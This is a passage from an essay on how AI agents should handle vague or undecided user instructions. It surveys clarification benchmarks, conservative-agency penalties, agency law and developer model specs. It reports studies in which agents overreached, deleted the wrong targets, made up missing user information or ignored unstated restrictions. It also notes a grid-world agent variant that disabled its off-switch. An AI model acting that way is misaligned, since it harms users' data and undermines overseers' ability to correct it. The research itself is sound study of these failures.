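Users change their minds without announcing it, which is the most relevant feature for indeterminate intent. Some changes become possible as patience runs down, and each of these happens with a probability of 60%. The agent's questions can prompt others. If it asks about the colour, the shopper may reconsider and move to a neighbouring intent. She answers according to what she wanted when the agent asked, then changes her mind, so the agent can receive an honest answer that is already out of date. To keep the comparison fair, a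 change prompted by a question replaces one that could have happened later, so agents that ask more don't face a higher maximum number of changes.

Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that never asked for clarification with seven published clarification methods, all running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The table shows success rates for that agent and for the best published method in each setting.

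| Setting | Never asks | Best published method | Never asks, after a change of intent | Best method, after a change of intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | 52.5% | 56.0% | 45.9% | 51.6% |
| Retail | 49.9% | 70.2% | 33.3% | 59.4% |
| Airline | 46.6% | 59.0% | 28.7% | 39.9% |

Asking helped much more in customer service than in shopping, which the researchers attribute to the more serious consequences of errors in customer service. The airline figures are noisy because they come from only 208 samples. Asking badly could be worse than not asking at all, as with one of the seven methods, which succeeded only 45.6% of the time on WebShop. Even the best method on WebShop uncovered only about 48% of the hidden requirements.

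The researchers also looked at 16,596 real sessions from ten weeks on a commercial agent platform. Of the sessions on which both of their judges agreed, 23.7% showed some misaligned intent. These misaligned sessions took more tool calls and received lower scores on average. The percentage excludes sessions on which the judges disagreed, which might well include those where it was hardest to tell what the user wanted.

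Drift-Bench++ is closer to MacFarlane's worry than other tests, because a question in it can change what the user wants. But its users only switch from one complete, checkable intent to another, so it can measure how well agents follow these changes but not how they deal with an indeterminate intent. For example, no intent in the graph represents a shopper who is torn between black and grey. The nearest match is an intent with no colour requirement, under which any colour counts as a success. The benchmark would therefore treat her as indifferent and pass an agent that picked a colour for her without asking.

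### Questions that recover hidden details

Other research on clarification starts from a complete answer and hides part of it. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, remove answers from a user profile step by step and train a model to ask questions that recover them. In *Learning to Clarify*, each training task starts with a very detailed description of a photograph, and software removes between 1 and 15 details from it. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and its reward is the share of missing details it recovers.

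When the assistant could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask and not just to guess. In a study, 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture they could see. The trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained one. People using it answered fewer questions per round (2.81 on average, compared with 4.90) and finished sooner, although each question was about 21 words longer.

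Deciding when to stop asking was harder. When the trained assistant chose how many questions to ask, it tended to ask too few, and it recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details than when it asked one question for each. Similarly, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues noticed that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they put more effort into reasoning. The models seemed to spend that effort on improving the reply rather than on checking whether they had understood the request.

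The people in the image study could look at the target picture at any time. *Learning to Clarify* acknowledges that this gave them a stable goal, while people who delegate real work may have uncertain or changing preferences. Its results are therefore good evidence about cases like the recordings, but less so about the logs, where the researcher has no stable goal to consult.

### Answering every reading at once

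Sometimes the agent can avoid both asking and choosing. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list the possible readings of a request and give an answer for each. If someone asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model writes a labelled search for each reading.

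It found all the valid answers for 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a text and 74.1% of ambiguous database requests. Its answers about texts also scored higher on similarity to the correct answers (83.0) than those of a method that asks clarifying questions (75.1). However, it also treats some unambiguous questions as ambiguous. For unambiguous questions about a text, only about 41% of the answers it listed were correct, so users would have to skip a fair number of them.

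This approach suits indeterminate intent in one respect, because someone who hadn't decided whether the limit applied to horror films can look at both lists without ever deciding. That works because a second list does no harm. But the agent can't both keep the logs and delete them. It could describe the two outcomes and let the researcher pick, but that is another way of asking.

The number of readings also grows quickly. The researcher's two open points already give four readings, and a third would give eight. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five and suggest that asking questions may be better when there are more.

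### When to ask anyway

A new answer still has value. The logs belong to the researcher's team and she is in charge of the clear-out, so she has the authority to decide what happens to them. If she says "delete them", the agent has a new instruction, which is as binding as it would be if she had thought of it on Monday.

The case for asking therefore rests on who should decide, and it can be strong even when there is nothing to find out. The value-of-information rule can allow for this if we add a term. Let d be how much the researcher would mind the agent settling the point without her. The agent should then ask if

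V(q) + d > c.

V(q) alone is enough to justify asking about the recordings. The agent has no reason to ask about the order of deletion, since both V(q) and d are zero. V(q) is also zero for the logs, because the user has no prior wish to discover, so the agent should ask if d is greater than c. She would probably be annoyed to find that it had deleted the logs without asking, so it should ask unless she is very busy. For the planning document, d may well be smaller than c, because she has no strong feelings about it and would find a question about every borderline file very annoying.

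The agent doesn't have to estimate d each time, since it could ask the user once which kinds of decisions she likes to make herself. She may partly make up that answer on the spot too, but she only has to give it once, and she can correct it when the agent asks too much or too little.

Asking the user is less useful when she is in no position to decide. Ten minutes before the demo, she will give whatever answer ends the discussion fastest. She also needs the relevant facts. Her decision may depend on whether she sees only the storage bill or only the name of the colleague who ran the old analysis, so the agent should show her both at once.

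Asking the user a question can also make her less careful about the rest of the job. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people do everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock, with help from an AI assistant that either answered directly or asked two questions first. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of its recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. For recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, the figures were 52% and 39%. People who had answered questions also spent less time reading, about 55 seconds compared with 81.

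People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a recommendation if the mistake was in a part of the task they had just been asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, respect their answer, and then recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60% of such recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The effect may come partly from the recommendations reflecting people's answers. Either way, an agent that has asked the researcher about the logs should be especially careful when it changes them, because she may be more likely to accept the result.

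The agent should also be careful about what it infers from her reply. If she says to keep the recordings because of a promise to a colleague, the agent can reasonably expect her to want that colleague's other recordings kept. If she hesitates and then says, "Oh, just delete the logs," she has decided only about the 2024 logs, and the agent shouldn't take her answer as permission to delete the 2025 logs.

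## Conservative action as the default

Suppose the researcher is on a flight until late Thursday and can't answer questions. The demo is on Friday morning, and the agent has to do something about the drive in the meantime. The usual advice is to act conservatively, but that can mean at least five things.

To see how they differ, suppose the drive is full and the demo needs 300 GB. The junk that clearly has to be deleted takes up 320 GB in 2,000 files, and the logs take up 400 GB in a single folder. Deleted files go to a bin, where they take up space until someone empties it.

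| Policy | What the agent does | Room for the demo? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Leaves every file where it is | No |
| Change as little as possible | Deletes one folder, the logs | Yes |
| Keep every change reversible | Moves the junk to the bin and doesn't empty it | No |
| Stay within clearly granted permission | Deletes the junk and the colleague's recordings | Yes |
| Do the determinate part and report the rest | Deletes the junk, keeps the doubtful items and lists them | Yes |

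Doing nothing fails, although it seems safest, because every reading of the researcher's request requires removing the junk. The result of the second policy depends on how the agent measures change. If it counts folders and files, it deletes the logs, and if it counts gigabytes, it deletes the junk. The third would let the agent move the live database to the bin for an hour because it could put the database back, even though the product would be down in the meantime. The fourth goes wrong because the researcher's words cover the recordings, which are old and which nobody needs on Friday, and she forgot to mention her promise.

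Under the fifth policy, the agent has to work from what it knows. It can't yet rule out eight readings, which match on the junk and the database but differ on the recordings, the logs and the planning document. So it leaves those three alone and tells her. This protects the recordings even though the agent doesn't know about the promise.

### Attainable utility preservation

Researchers proposed conservative agents years before anyone gave a language model access to their files. Their worry was that designers would give a robot the wrong reward function and that it would break something before they could correct it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, published the details of Turner's penalty on changing how well an agent could pursue other goals:

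Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here R is the reward for the task, a is an action in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ measures how well the agent could achieve the i-th auxiliary goal after acting. Scale(s) is the sum of these values if the agent does nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals for the drive, rerunning the 2024 analysis and storing new files. If the agent does nothing, it can achieve 8 on the first and 2 on the second, so the scale is 10. With λ at 2/3, close to the 0.67 that Turner and his co-authors used by default, the actions score as follows:

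| Action | Task reward | Rerun | Store | Penalty | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the junk | 0.6 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Delete the logs | 1 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0.2 |

The agent deletes the junk. It would delete the logs if λ were below about 0.44 and do nothing if λ were above 2, so the result depends heavily on λ, which somebody has to choose.

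A third of the penalty for deleting the logs comes from the extra space, which is what the researcher asked for. Turner and his co-authors penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch gains the ability to achieve almost everything. In their tests, a variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch. The full method got the best outcome in all five of their small grid worlds, and in one of them five random auxiliary goals were enough. An ordinary learning agent got the best outcome in two of the five.

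The argument for the method is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals has probably preserved its ability to pursue the correct one, even if it doesn't know which one that is. The formula doesn't include a correct objective, so the agent can still use it when there isn't one, but the reason for using it is then different. There is no correct objective for the logs, but keeping them leaves the researcher able to carry out whichever decision she makes.

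Later work took a similar approach. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else there afterwards, and so rewards the agent for staying able to complete unknown future tasks. It also argues that reversibility is too crude a test. Breaking an egg for an omelette and setting the kitchen on fire are both irreversible, so an agent that has to break the egg has no further reason to avoid the fire. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops his earlier method further as "conservative agency". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does without a true reward and adjusts λ automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones, though somebody still has to decide which outcomes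 are bad.

### Conservative compared with what?

All these methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which action counts as conservative. Suppose the storage provider deletes logs after two years unless someone renews them, and the deadline is Wednesday. Renewing the logs is the conservative action if the baseline is the drive as it is now, but it counts as interference if the baseline is what would happen without the agent.

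Turner and colleagues found problems with both baselines. An agent that compared the world with its starting state blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a worker. An agent that compared the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

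Krakovna and colleagues object to this with an example. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. They recommend a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning, but they admit that it often isn't obvious what "doing nothing" should mean.

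The researcher's wishes settle some of this. She wants the demo to go ahead and doesn't want to lose things she hasn't decided about, so the agent should renew the logs if that costs little. The agent could not have got that answer from a baseline. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes the related criticism that such baselines ignore human preferences and may lead an agent to avoid every side effect, including welcome ones.

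### Reading preferences from the drive itself

An agent might learn which side effects matter by observing its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their homes and workplaces to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where Alice has been walking and finds an unbroken vase, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

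Their algorithm simulates what Alice could have done before the robot arrived and looks for the preferences θ that make the present state s₀ most likely, by maximising ln p(s₀ | θ). In one test, the robot had to go to a door and inferred that it should also put a battery in a toy train. Under methods that penalise change, the robot avoided the battery because using it up was a side effect.

This approach would work well for the database on the researcher's drive, because someone backs it up every night, which suggests that somebody wants it. The logs are harder to interpret, because nobody has deleted them in two years but nobody may have thought about them either. In the vase example, a longer period without breakage is stronger evidence that Alice cares, because she has to keep walking around the vase, whereas a folder that nobody opens can survive for years without anyone caring about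 it.

Shah and his co-authors show a similar limitation. When the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, the algorithm gave it almost no weight and the robot walked over it. (It avoided the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it.)

They assume that Alice has a true reward function and score the robot against it. If the researcher has no settled preference about the logs, the algorithm will still give them a weight. A weight of zero would mean she is indifferent, and there is no weight that would mean she is torn. So the method can help an agent find wishes like the one about the recordings, but it can also misrepresent an unresolved preference as a settled one.

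The inferred preferences also conflict with her request, because they mostly favour leaving things as they are and she asked for a clear-out because she didn't like how things were. Shah and colleagues added the two sets of preferences together with an adjustable weight, and suggested that a robot might do better to tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her.

### Assuming the worst

A third approach is pessimism. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions affect the world and the rewards it receives. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable hypothesis, and a parameter controls how many hypotheses it considers. Pessimism makes the agent reluctant to try anything new, so it can also hand a decision to a mentor.

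Given an assumption about the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers can't say which events they fear. In the long run, it also performs roughly as well as its mentor or better, and it defers to the mentor less and less often.

This agent would probably not delete the live database, because doing so would be unprecedented. But the first clear-out of the drive would also be unprecedented, so the researcher might have to do one herself before the agent would.

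Here the agent can learn about the true reward from experience. If we replace the hypotheses with admissible readings, none of them is the true one with respect to the logs. If the readings share a scale, the agent can still guard against the worst one, which amounts to maximin and leads it to compress the logs. The result about deferring less often is harder to keep. It makes sense if the mentor's decisions follow a stable pattern the agent can learn. If new jobs keep raising points that the researcher has never settled, the agent should keep deferring on those.

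### How current agents behave

In tests, agents tend to guess when an instruction is incomplete. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) used 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. The 2,208 prompts varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents didn't need permission to act, and a program checked their changes against one correct action.

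When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56 to 68% of runs, depending on the agent. Accuracy suffered most when the target was vague. Agents got 67.9% of their actions right when the prompt named a unique target, but only 8.6% at the vaguest level. The vaguer prompts used phrases like "the old one", which is close to the researcher's "the old stuff".

The models acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They differed in what they did instead of acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40% of all runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's Codex software but in 10.5% with another program, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that this depends on whether the software gives the model an explicit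 way to ask.

Agents also tend to treat whatever nobody has forbidden as permitted, rather than staying within the permission they were clearly given. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions missing. With full instructions, agents respected the restrictions in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents respected them in only 4.7% of runs but finished the work about as often (77.5%, compared with 77.0%), and none of these runs did both. The test is harsh because it holds agents to rules that nobody told them, but the agents also seldom asked about restrictions. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering every question the agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

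Other benchmarks measure how much worse an agent does when it can't get an answer. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps, where the agent has to clarify a request, report that something is impossible or get approval for a costly step. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% under normal conditions, 78.1% when it had the user's information from the start, and only 12.8% when the simulated user refused to tell it anything. Some agents noticed that information was missing and made it up.

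The 12.8% figure comes closest to the case of a researcher on a plane. But it doesn't measure how well a conservative agent would serve her, because an agent that did the clear part of a task and reported the rest would also have been scored as a failure. A benchmark that gave partial credit for this would be more useful here.

Agents can adjust how often they ask questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from longer tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of one set of 100 when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting beside it and 124 when told that the user was very busy, and the improvement from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. But agents often fail to ask for information that only the user can provide. The best agent in *iPrefBench* (2026), a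 test of agents that operate phones, asked for 44.3% of such information by default.

Like Drift-Bench++, all five benchmarks assume that a correct answer exists, and Pu and colleagues explicitly exclude requests with several valid interpretations. An agent that guesses about details like the recordings will probably guess about the logs too, but nobody has measured this directly. Several of the models are also no longer the strongest available.

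### Whether caution is what the user wants

One objection to the fifth policy is that keeping the logs takes a side, because the record-first reading requires it. This is true, but the researcher can still delete the logs later, whereas she couldn't restore them if the agent had deleted them.

In the earlier scoring, compressing the logs scored 6 on either reading, and the better of deleting and keeping them scored 10. Suppose the agent instead keeps the logs, tells the researcher, and lets her decide when she lands. Let d be the number of points lost to the delay on the space-first reading. Waiting then scores 10 − d on that reading and 10 on the other, so it beats compressing on both as long as d is below 4.

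That calculation assumes she reads the report and makes up her mind. If she never does, the agent has in effect chosen the record-first reading for her. Delay can also do too much harm. If the junk came to only 200 GB, keeping the logs where they are would ruin the demo, which she definitely wants to go ahead. The agent should then look for a step that saves the demo without destroying the logs, such as moving them to rented storage for a week if it has permission to spend the money. Sometimes there is no such step, as with the patient under anaesthetic, for whom waiting was one of the two grave options.

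Another objection is that a cautious agent will be useless. A list of 2,000 files that the agent wasn't quite sure about won't help the researcher much. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, agents with λ above 1 never ended a run by reaching their goal. Agents can also ask too much, as GPT-5.2 did in 38% of the LHAW runs in which it asked anything.

But an agent doesn't have to be equally cautious about everything. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to decide when a question is worth asking. It asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and across both vague and clear instructions it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. An error rate of about one in six is tolerable when deciding whether to ask a question, but not when deciding whether to delete something. Ji and colleagues found the most overreach in shared systems such as deployment and traffic control.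 They suggest keeping a person involved when an agent works on those systems and allowing more autonomy when a mistake can affect only one object.

The user also has to want the agent to be cautious. The researcher probably has a settled wish that nobody destroy her team's data before she has decided what to do with it. The admissible readings of her instruction differ on what should finally happen to the logs, but they can all include this wish. If they do, leaving the logs alone for now is a determinate part of her instruction, and the agent isn't imposing its own preference. As with asking, the case is weaker for the planning document, but keeping it does almost no harm and takes up one line in the report.

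Another user might have said, "I'd rather lose a few files than come back to a list of questions." An agent that kept the logs and sent this user the questions would look careful, but it would be going against a preference the user already had.

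## Following convention and reasonable expectation

When the researcher can't answer questions, an agent can default to what people normally do instead of to caution. Where her intention doesn't settle what "clear out the old stuff" covers, the agent reads it as a reasonable person in its role would, such as a competent office assistant who knows the team. If the team normally archives plans after a year, the agent clears out the 13-month-old planning document, whether or not she had a cut-off in mind.

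This makes the target public, since a colleague could check the agent's reading against her message, the drive and the team's habits without knowing anything about her state of mind. On this proposal, the agent needs to know only what someone who gives such an instruction can fairly expect. MacFarlane's point that the shared meaning of "old" doesn't fix what she meant by it is therefore no objection, because the agent isn't trying to recover what she meant.

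### What a human agent may do

Courts have dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries, because merchants, builders and bankers act on behalf of other people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the American rules, and judges often cite it. Under section 2.01, agents have actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal (the person they act for) has communicated, that the principal wants them to do it.

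Section 2.02 covers actions the principal didn't specify. Agents may take any action that the principal's communications state or imply, and any that is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, uses the example of a customer who asks for a brake repair. The customer needn't separately authorise the use of a half-inch socket or which way to turn it, but the request doesn't cover a laboratory for developing new braking technology.

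The section also gives priority to what the agent knows the principal meant. If the agent doesn't know, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the words, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty.

Incidental authority can extend to things the principal never thought about. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case about homeowners whose roofers had opened packages of shingles with contract terms on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, although few people have any intention about the wrapping on their shingles. An AI agent that installs a program and accepts the licence does something similar for its user. (The Restatement's drafters excluded computer programs from their definition of an agent, so these rules are a model for AI agents and not law that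 applies to them directly.)

### An order for sugar

The classic case on ambiguous instructions is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius, adding that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents could get only about 400 tons at his price, so they shipped that, and he refused to accept it. He said he had wanted a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The agents had read his letter as allowing them to send the sugar in parts.

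The first court sided with the agents, the next with Livingston, and the Lords with the agents again. The Lords' rule has lasted. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an American court said that if the language is ambiguous and the agent in good faith adopts a permissible reading, the principal can't disown the act by saying he intended something else.

An agent could appeal to this rule whether it deleted the logs or kept them. The rule therefore resembles the standard that at least one admissible reading should fit everything an agent does. But a permissible reading in the legal sense depends on what the agent had reason to know, whereas an admissible reading has to fit everything the user has settled. Suppose the agent deletes the colleague's recordings with no reason to know about the promise. A court might well excuse the agent because the user's words covered the recordings, even though she definitely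 wanted them kept.

The rule determines who bears the loss when a principal writes an unclear order. It doesn't show that Livingston wanted 400 tons of sugar, which he plainly didn't.

The rule also does not let agents ignore an ambiguity they can see. In the English case *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff, one of the appeal judges, said that an agent relying on this rule must have acted reasonably. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, it may be right to ask the principal first, especially with modern communications. A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, but an AI agent can message the researcher in a second, so the rule gives it less excuse to guess.

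### Two ships called *Peerless*

Convention can also fail when everyone has a definite intention. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the buyers had agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The seller offered cotton from the December ship, but the buyers said they had meant the October one. The Court of Exchequer held that this, if true, gave them a good defence.

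LegalFly's *Case Summary* points out that the court in *Raffles* gave no reasons. The usual explanation, that the parties never agreed on the same thing, comes from the buyers' lawyer. This can't be the whole explanation, because courts often enforce contracts between people who had different terms in mind. Legal Guide reproduces a judgment that states the general rule that people have agreed to the other side's terms if a reasonable person would take their conduct as agreement, whatever they really intended. In *Raffles*, a reasonable person had no reason to think the contract meant one ship rather than the other.

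This case is the reverse of the logs. The buyers knew which ship they meant but public meaning didn't supply an answer, whereas the researcher has no answer about the planning document and the team's habits may supply one. If the drive had two folders called "Archive" and she told the agent to delete "the Archive folder", thinking of one of them, the agent would be in the seller's position. Neither folder would be the more reasonable reading, so her intention would be the only thing worth finding.

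A court can also decline to enforce a contract, which leaves the parties roughly where they were. An agent that finds no reasonable reading may not have a similar option, for example when waiting would ruin the demo.

### Defaults that make people speak up

Contract law also has rules for points the parties never mentioned. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, courts usually supply a reasonable price when a contract doesn't state one. But they generally won't enforce a written contract that leaves out the quantity.

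In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called rules of this second kind "penalty defaults". Most defaults copy what typical parties would have agreed to, so that the parties don't have to write it down. A penalty default gives at least one party a result it wouldn't want, so that it has a reason to say what it does want. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft. The court refused the millers their lost profits because a carrier wouldn't ordinarily expect a late delivery to stop a mill. This rule gives customers who risk unusual losses a reason to tell the carrier in advance.

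For a file-clearing agent, a penalty default might be never to delete the only copy of anything unless the user names it. Someone who wants the logs gone would then have to say so. The rule works best when the user knows what she wants but hasn't said it, to save effort. It can't help the researcher remember a promise she has forgotten, though it would have protected the recordings if they were the only copies. She has nothing to disclose about the logs, so the rule can at most prompt her to decide.

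For silence to count as assent, the user also has to know what will follow from it. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), agents arguably had authority to make contracts that would bind their principals unless the principals objected. The court held that a jury could infer assent if the principals had let a reasonable time pass in silence. An agent that reports "I'll delete the logs on Monday unless you object" is relying on a similar rule, but it shouldn't take the researcher's silence as assent if she never opened the report.

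### King's reasonable hearer

The nearest parallel in philosophy is King's account in *The Metasemantics of Contextual Sensitivity*, which he developed separately from his work on underspecified remarks. King asks what determines what a word like "he" or "that" stands for on a particular occasion. Pointing doesn't determine it, because someone who points at a friend is also pointing at his shirt. The speaker's intention doesn't either, as an example from Marga Reimer shows. A woman in a park full of dogs says "That dog is Fido", thinking of one of them, but a sudden paralysis stops her from pointing or even glancing at it. King thinks that her words "that dog" don't stand for Fido, because nobody could tell which dog she meant.

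On his "coordination account", an object is what such a word stands for on a given occasion (its "semantic value") if and only if:

1. the speaker intends it to be, and
2. a competent, attentive, reasonable hearer who knows the common ground of the conversation would know that the speaker intends this.

The common ground is roughly what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted. A particular hearer may still misunderstand. If the researcher's request is clear to anyone who knows the team's archiving rule, and an agent misreads it because it overlooked the rule, her wording is not at fault.

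King still requires the speaker's intention as well as the condition on the hearer. He even rejects some correct guesses. In an example from Josep Macià, someone points at a picture of Ernie and says "He is smart." The frame has two sides, and the audience sees a different picture of Ernie on the other side, which the speaker doesn't know about. The audience thinks of the right person, but only by luck, so on King's account "he" has no semantic value.

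In the logs example, the user has no intention for a reasonable hearer to know, so both conditions fail. Using convention to fill the gap would mean dropping the first condition and rewriting the second to be about what a reasonable hearer would do with the request, which King's theory doesn't cover.

### Conventions that developers write

Conventions grow out of what people expect of each other, and AI developers now publish rules that set expectations for their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and regards instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want, but it also expects models to use judgement where instructions don't explicitly address a situation. According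 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has models follow relevant social norms by default.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the same version, describes the Spec's rules about context. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, a model should state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. A model should also keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.

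OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). That is right for the logs, where the model may raise considerations that would lead the user to reconsider but shouldn't treat its forecast of her eventual decision as one she has already made.

An earlier version, from October 2025, contained an explicit reasonable-person standard. OpenAI (2025) told its models to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If intent was unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess. If doubts remained about side effects, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. This comes close to acting on the determinate part of an instruction. In one example, much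 like the researcher's request, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the recommended reply offers to archive them instead so the user can recover them.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. In one example, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The business may have cared about formality and not thought of French speakers, or it may have wanted English regardless of the customer's language. If the rest of the instructions don't help, Claude might reply formally in both English and French. The constitution also suggests that Claude consider what a conscientious, effective professional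 would do in its position. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules, but the two companies' advice on unclear requests is much the same.

Both documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Four tests

One difficulty is that new kinds of work have no conventions. Office assistants have cleared out shared folders for decades, so the agent can follow their practice. But if the researcher asks an agent to run 200 other agents overnight and "keep the costs sensible", there is no established practice for how much each one may spend. A court would reason from the nearest familiar case and set a precedent. An agent can also reason by analogy, but its choice doesn't have a court's authority.

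Conventions can conflict. Storage managers commonly delete logs that nobody has opened for two years, while data analysts commonly keep raw records. Both customs apply to the 2024 logs, and the researcher is torn for much the same reasons that the customs differ. The reasonable person standard is also vague. If the team has no archiving rule, one reasonable assistant would delete the 13-month-old plan and another would keep it. Convention often rules out some readings of a request but still leaves more than one.

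Unusual users are a different problem, because convention is clear but wrong about what they mean. Suppose someone labels documents "OLD" once a client has approved them, and values those files most. Under section 2.02, an agent would have to follow his meaning if it knew about it, but could otherwise reasonably follow the usual one. Memory of earlier sessions helps, but it can also mislead. KIberblick reports that, under the new Spec, a model shouldn't store a request made in one particular context as a standing preference unless the user says so. Otherwise, the model could treat the researcher's one clear-out before a demo as a general preference for deleting things.

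The most serious worry is who writes the convention. Merchants know the customs of their trade and have some say in them, whereas most users have had no say in the Model Spec and have never read it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Anyone at the company can propose changes, a group drawn from several departments approves them, and public feedback has led to many revisions. This process is more open than it might be, but a developer can still change what an agent does for everybody with a single revision. In October, for instance, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. Mowshowitz regretted this, though he reports an AI model's view that the move makes no practical difference.

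There is some evidence that the Spec's rules match what people want. In a study of public input, OpenAI had a model rank answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. But the model had also learned from data on human preferences, so the agreement can't be attributed entirely to the written rules. OpenAI also notes that one sentence of the Spec, about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, can be interpreted in several ways that lead to different rankings.

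Reasonable expectation is also a weak check on developers over time, because people come to expect whatever their agents usually do. If a storage company's agent keeps everything whenever it is asked to clear a drive, that eventually becomes the normal way to clear a drive, and a user who ends up with a larger bill can't say that it surprised her. To object, she would need a standard other than convention, such as her own interests or terms she could fairly have been asked to accept.

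### Whether the target has changed

An agent that follows convention is still intent-aligned only if it departs from convention when it knows that the user wants something else. Suppose the team archives plans after a year, but the researcher says, "Leave all the plans." If the agent archives them anyway, it is aligned with the office rather than with her. To be aligned with her, it has to treat convention as a fallback, as the Restatement does by putting the meaning the agent knows was intended ahead of the reasonable reading.

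Where the researcher has settled what she wants, the fallback version is ordinary intent alignment. Convention is then evidence of her wishes, and it is usually good evidence, since nearly everyone wants a live customer database left alone. If the agent infers the wrong thing from convention, it has made a mistake about what she wants, like Christiano's assistant who buys apples.

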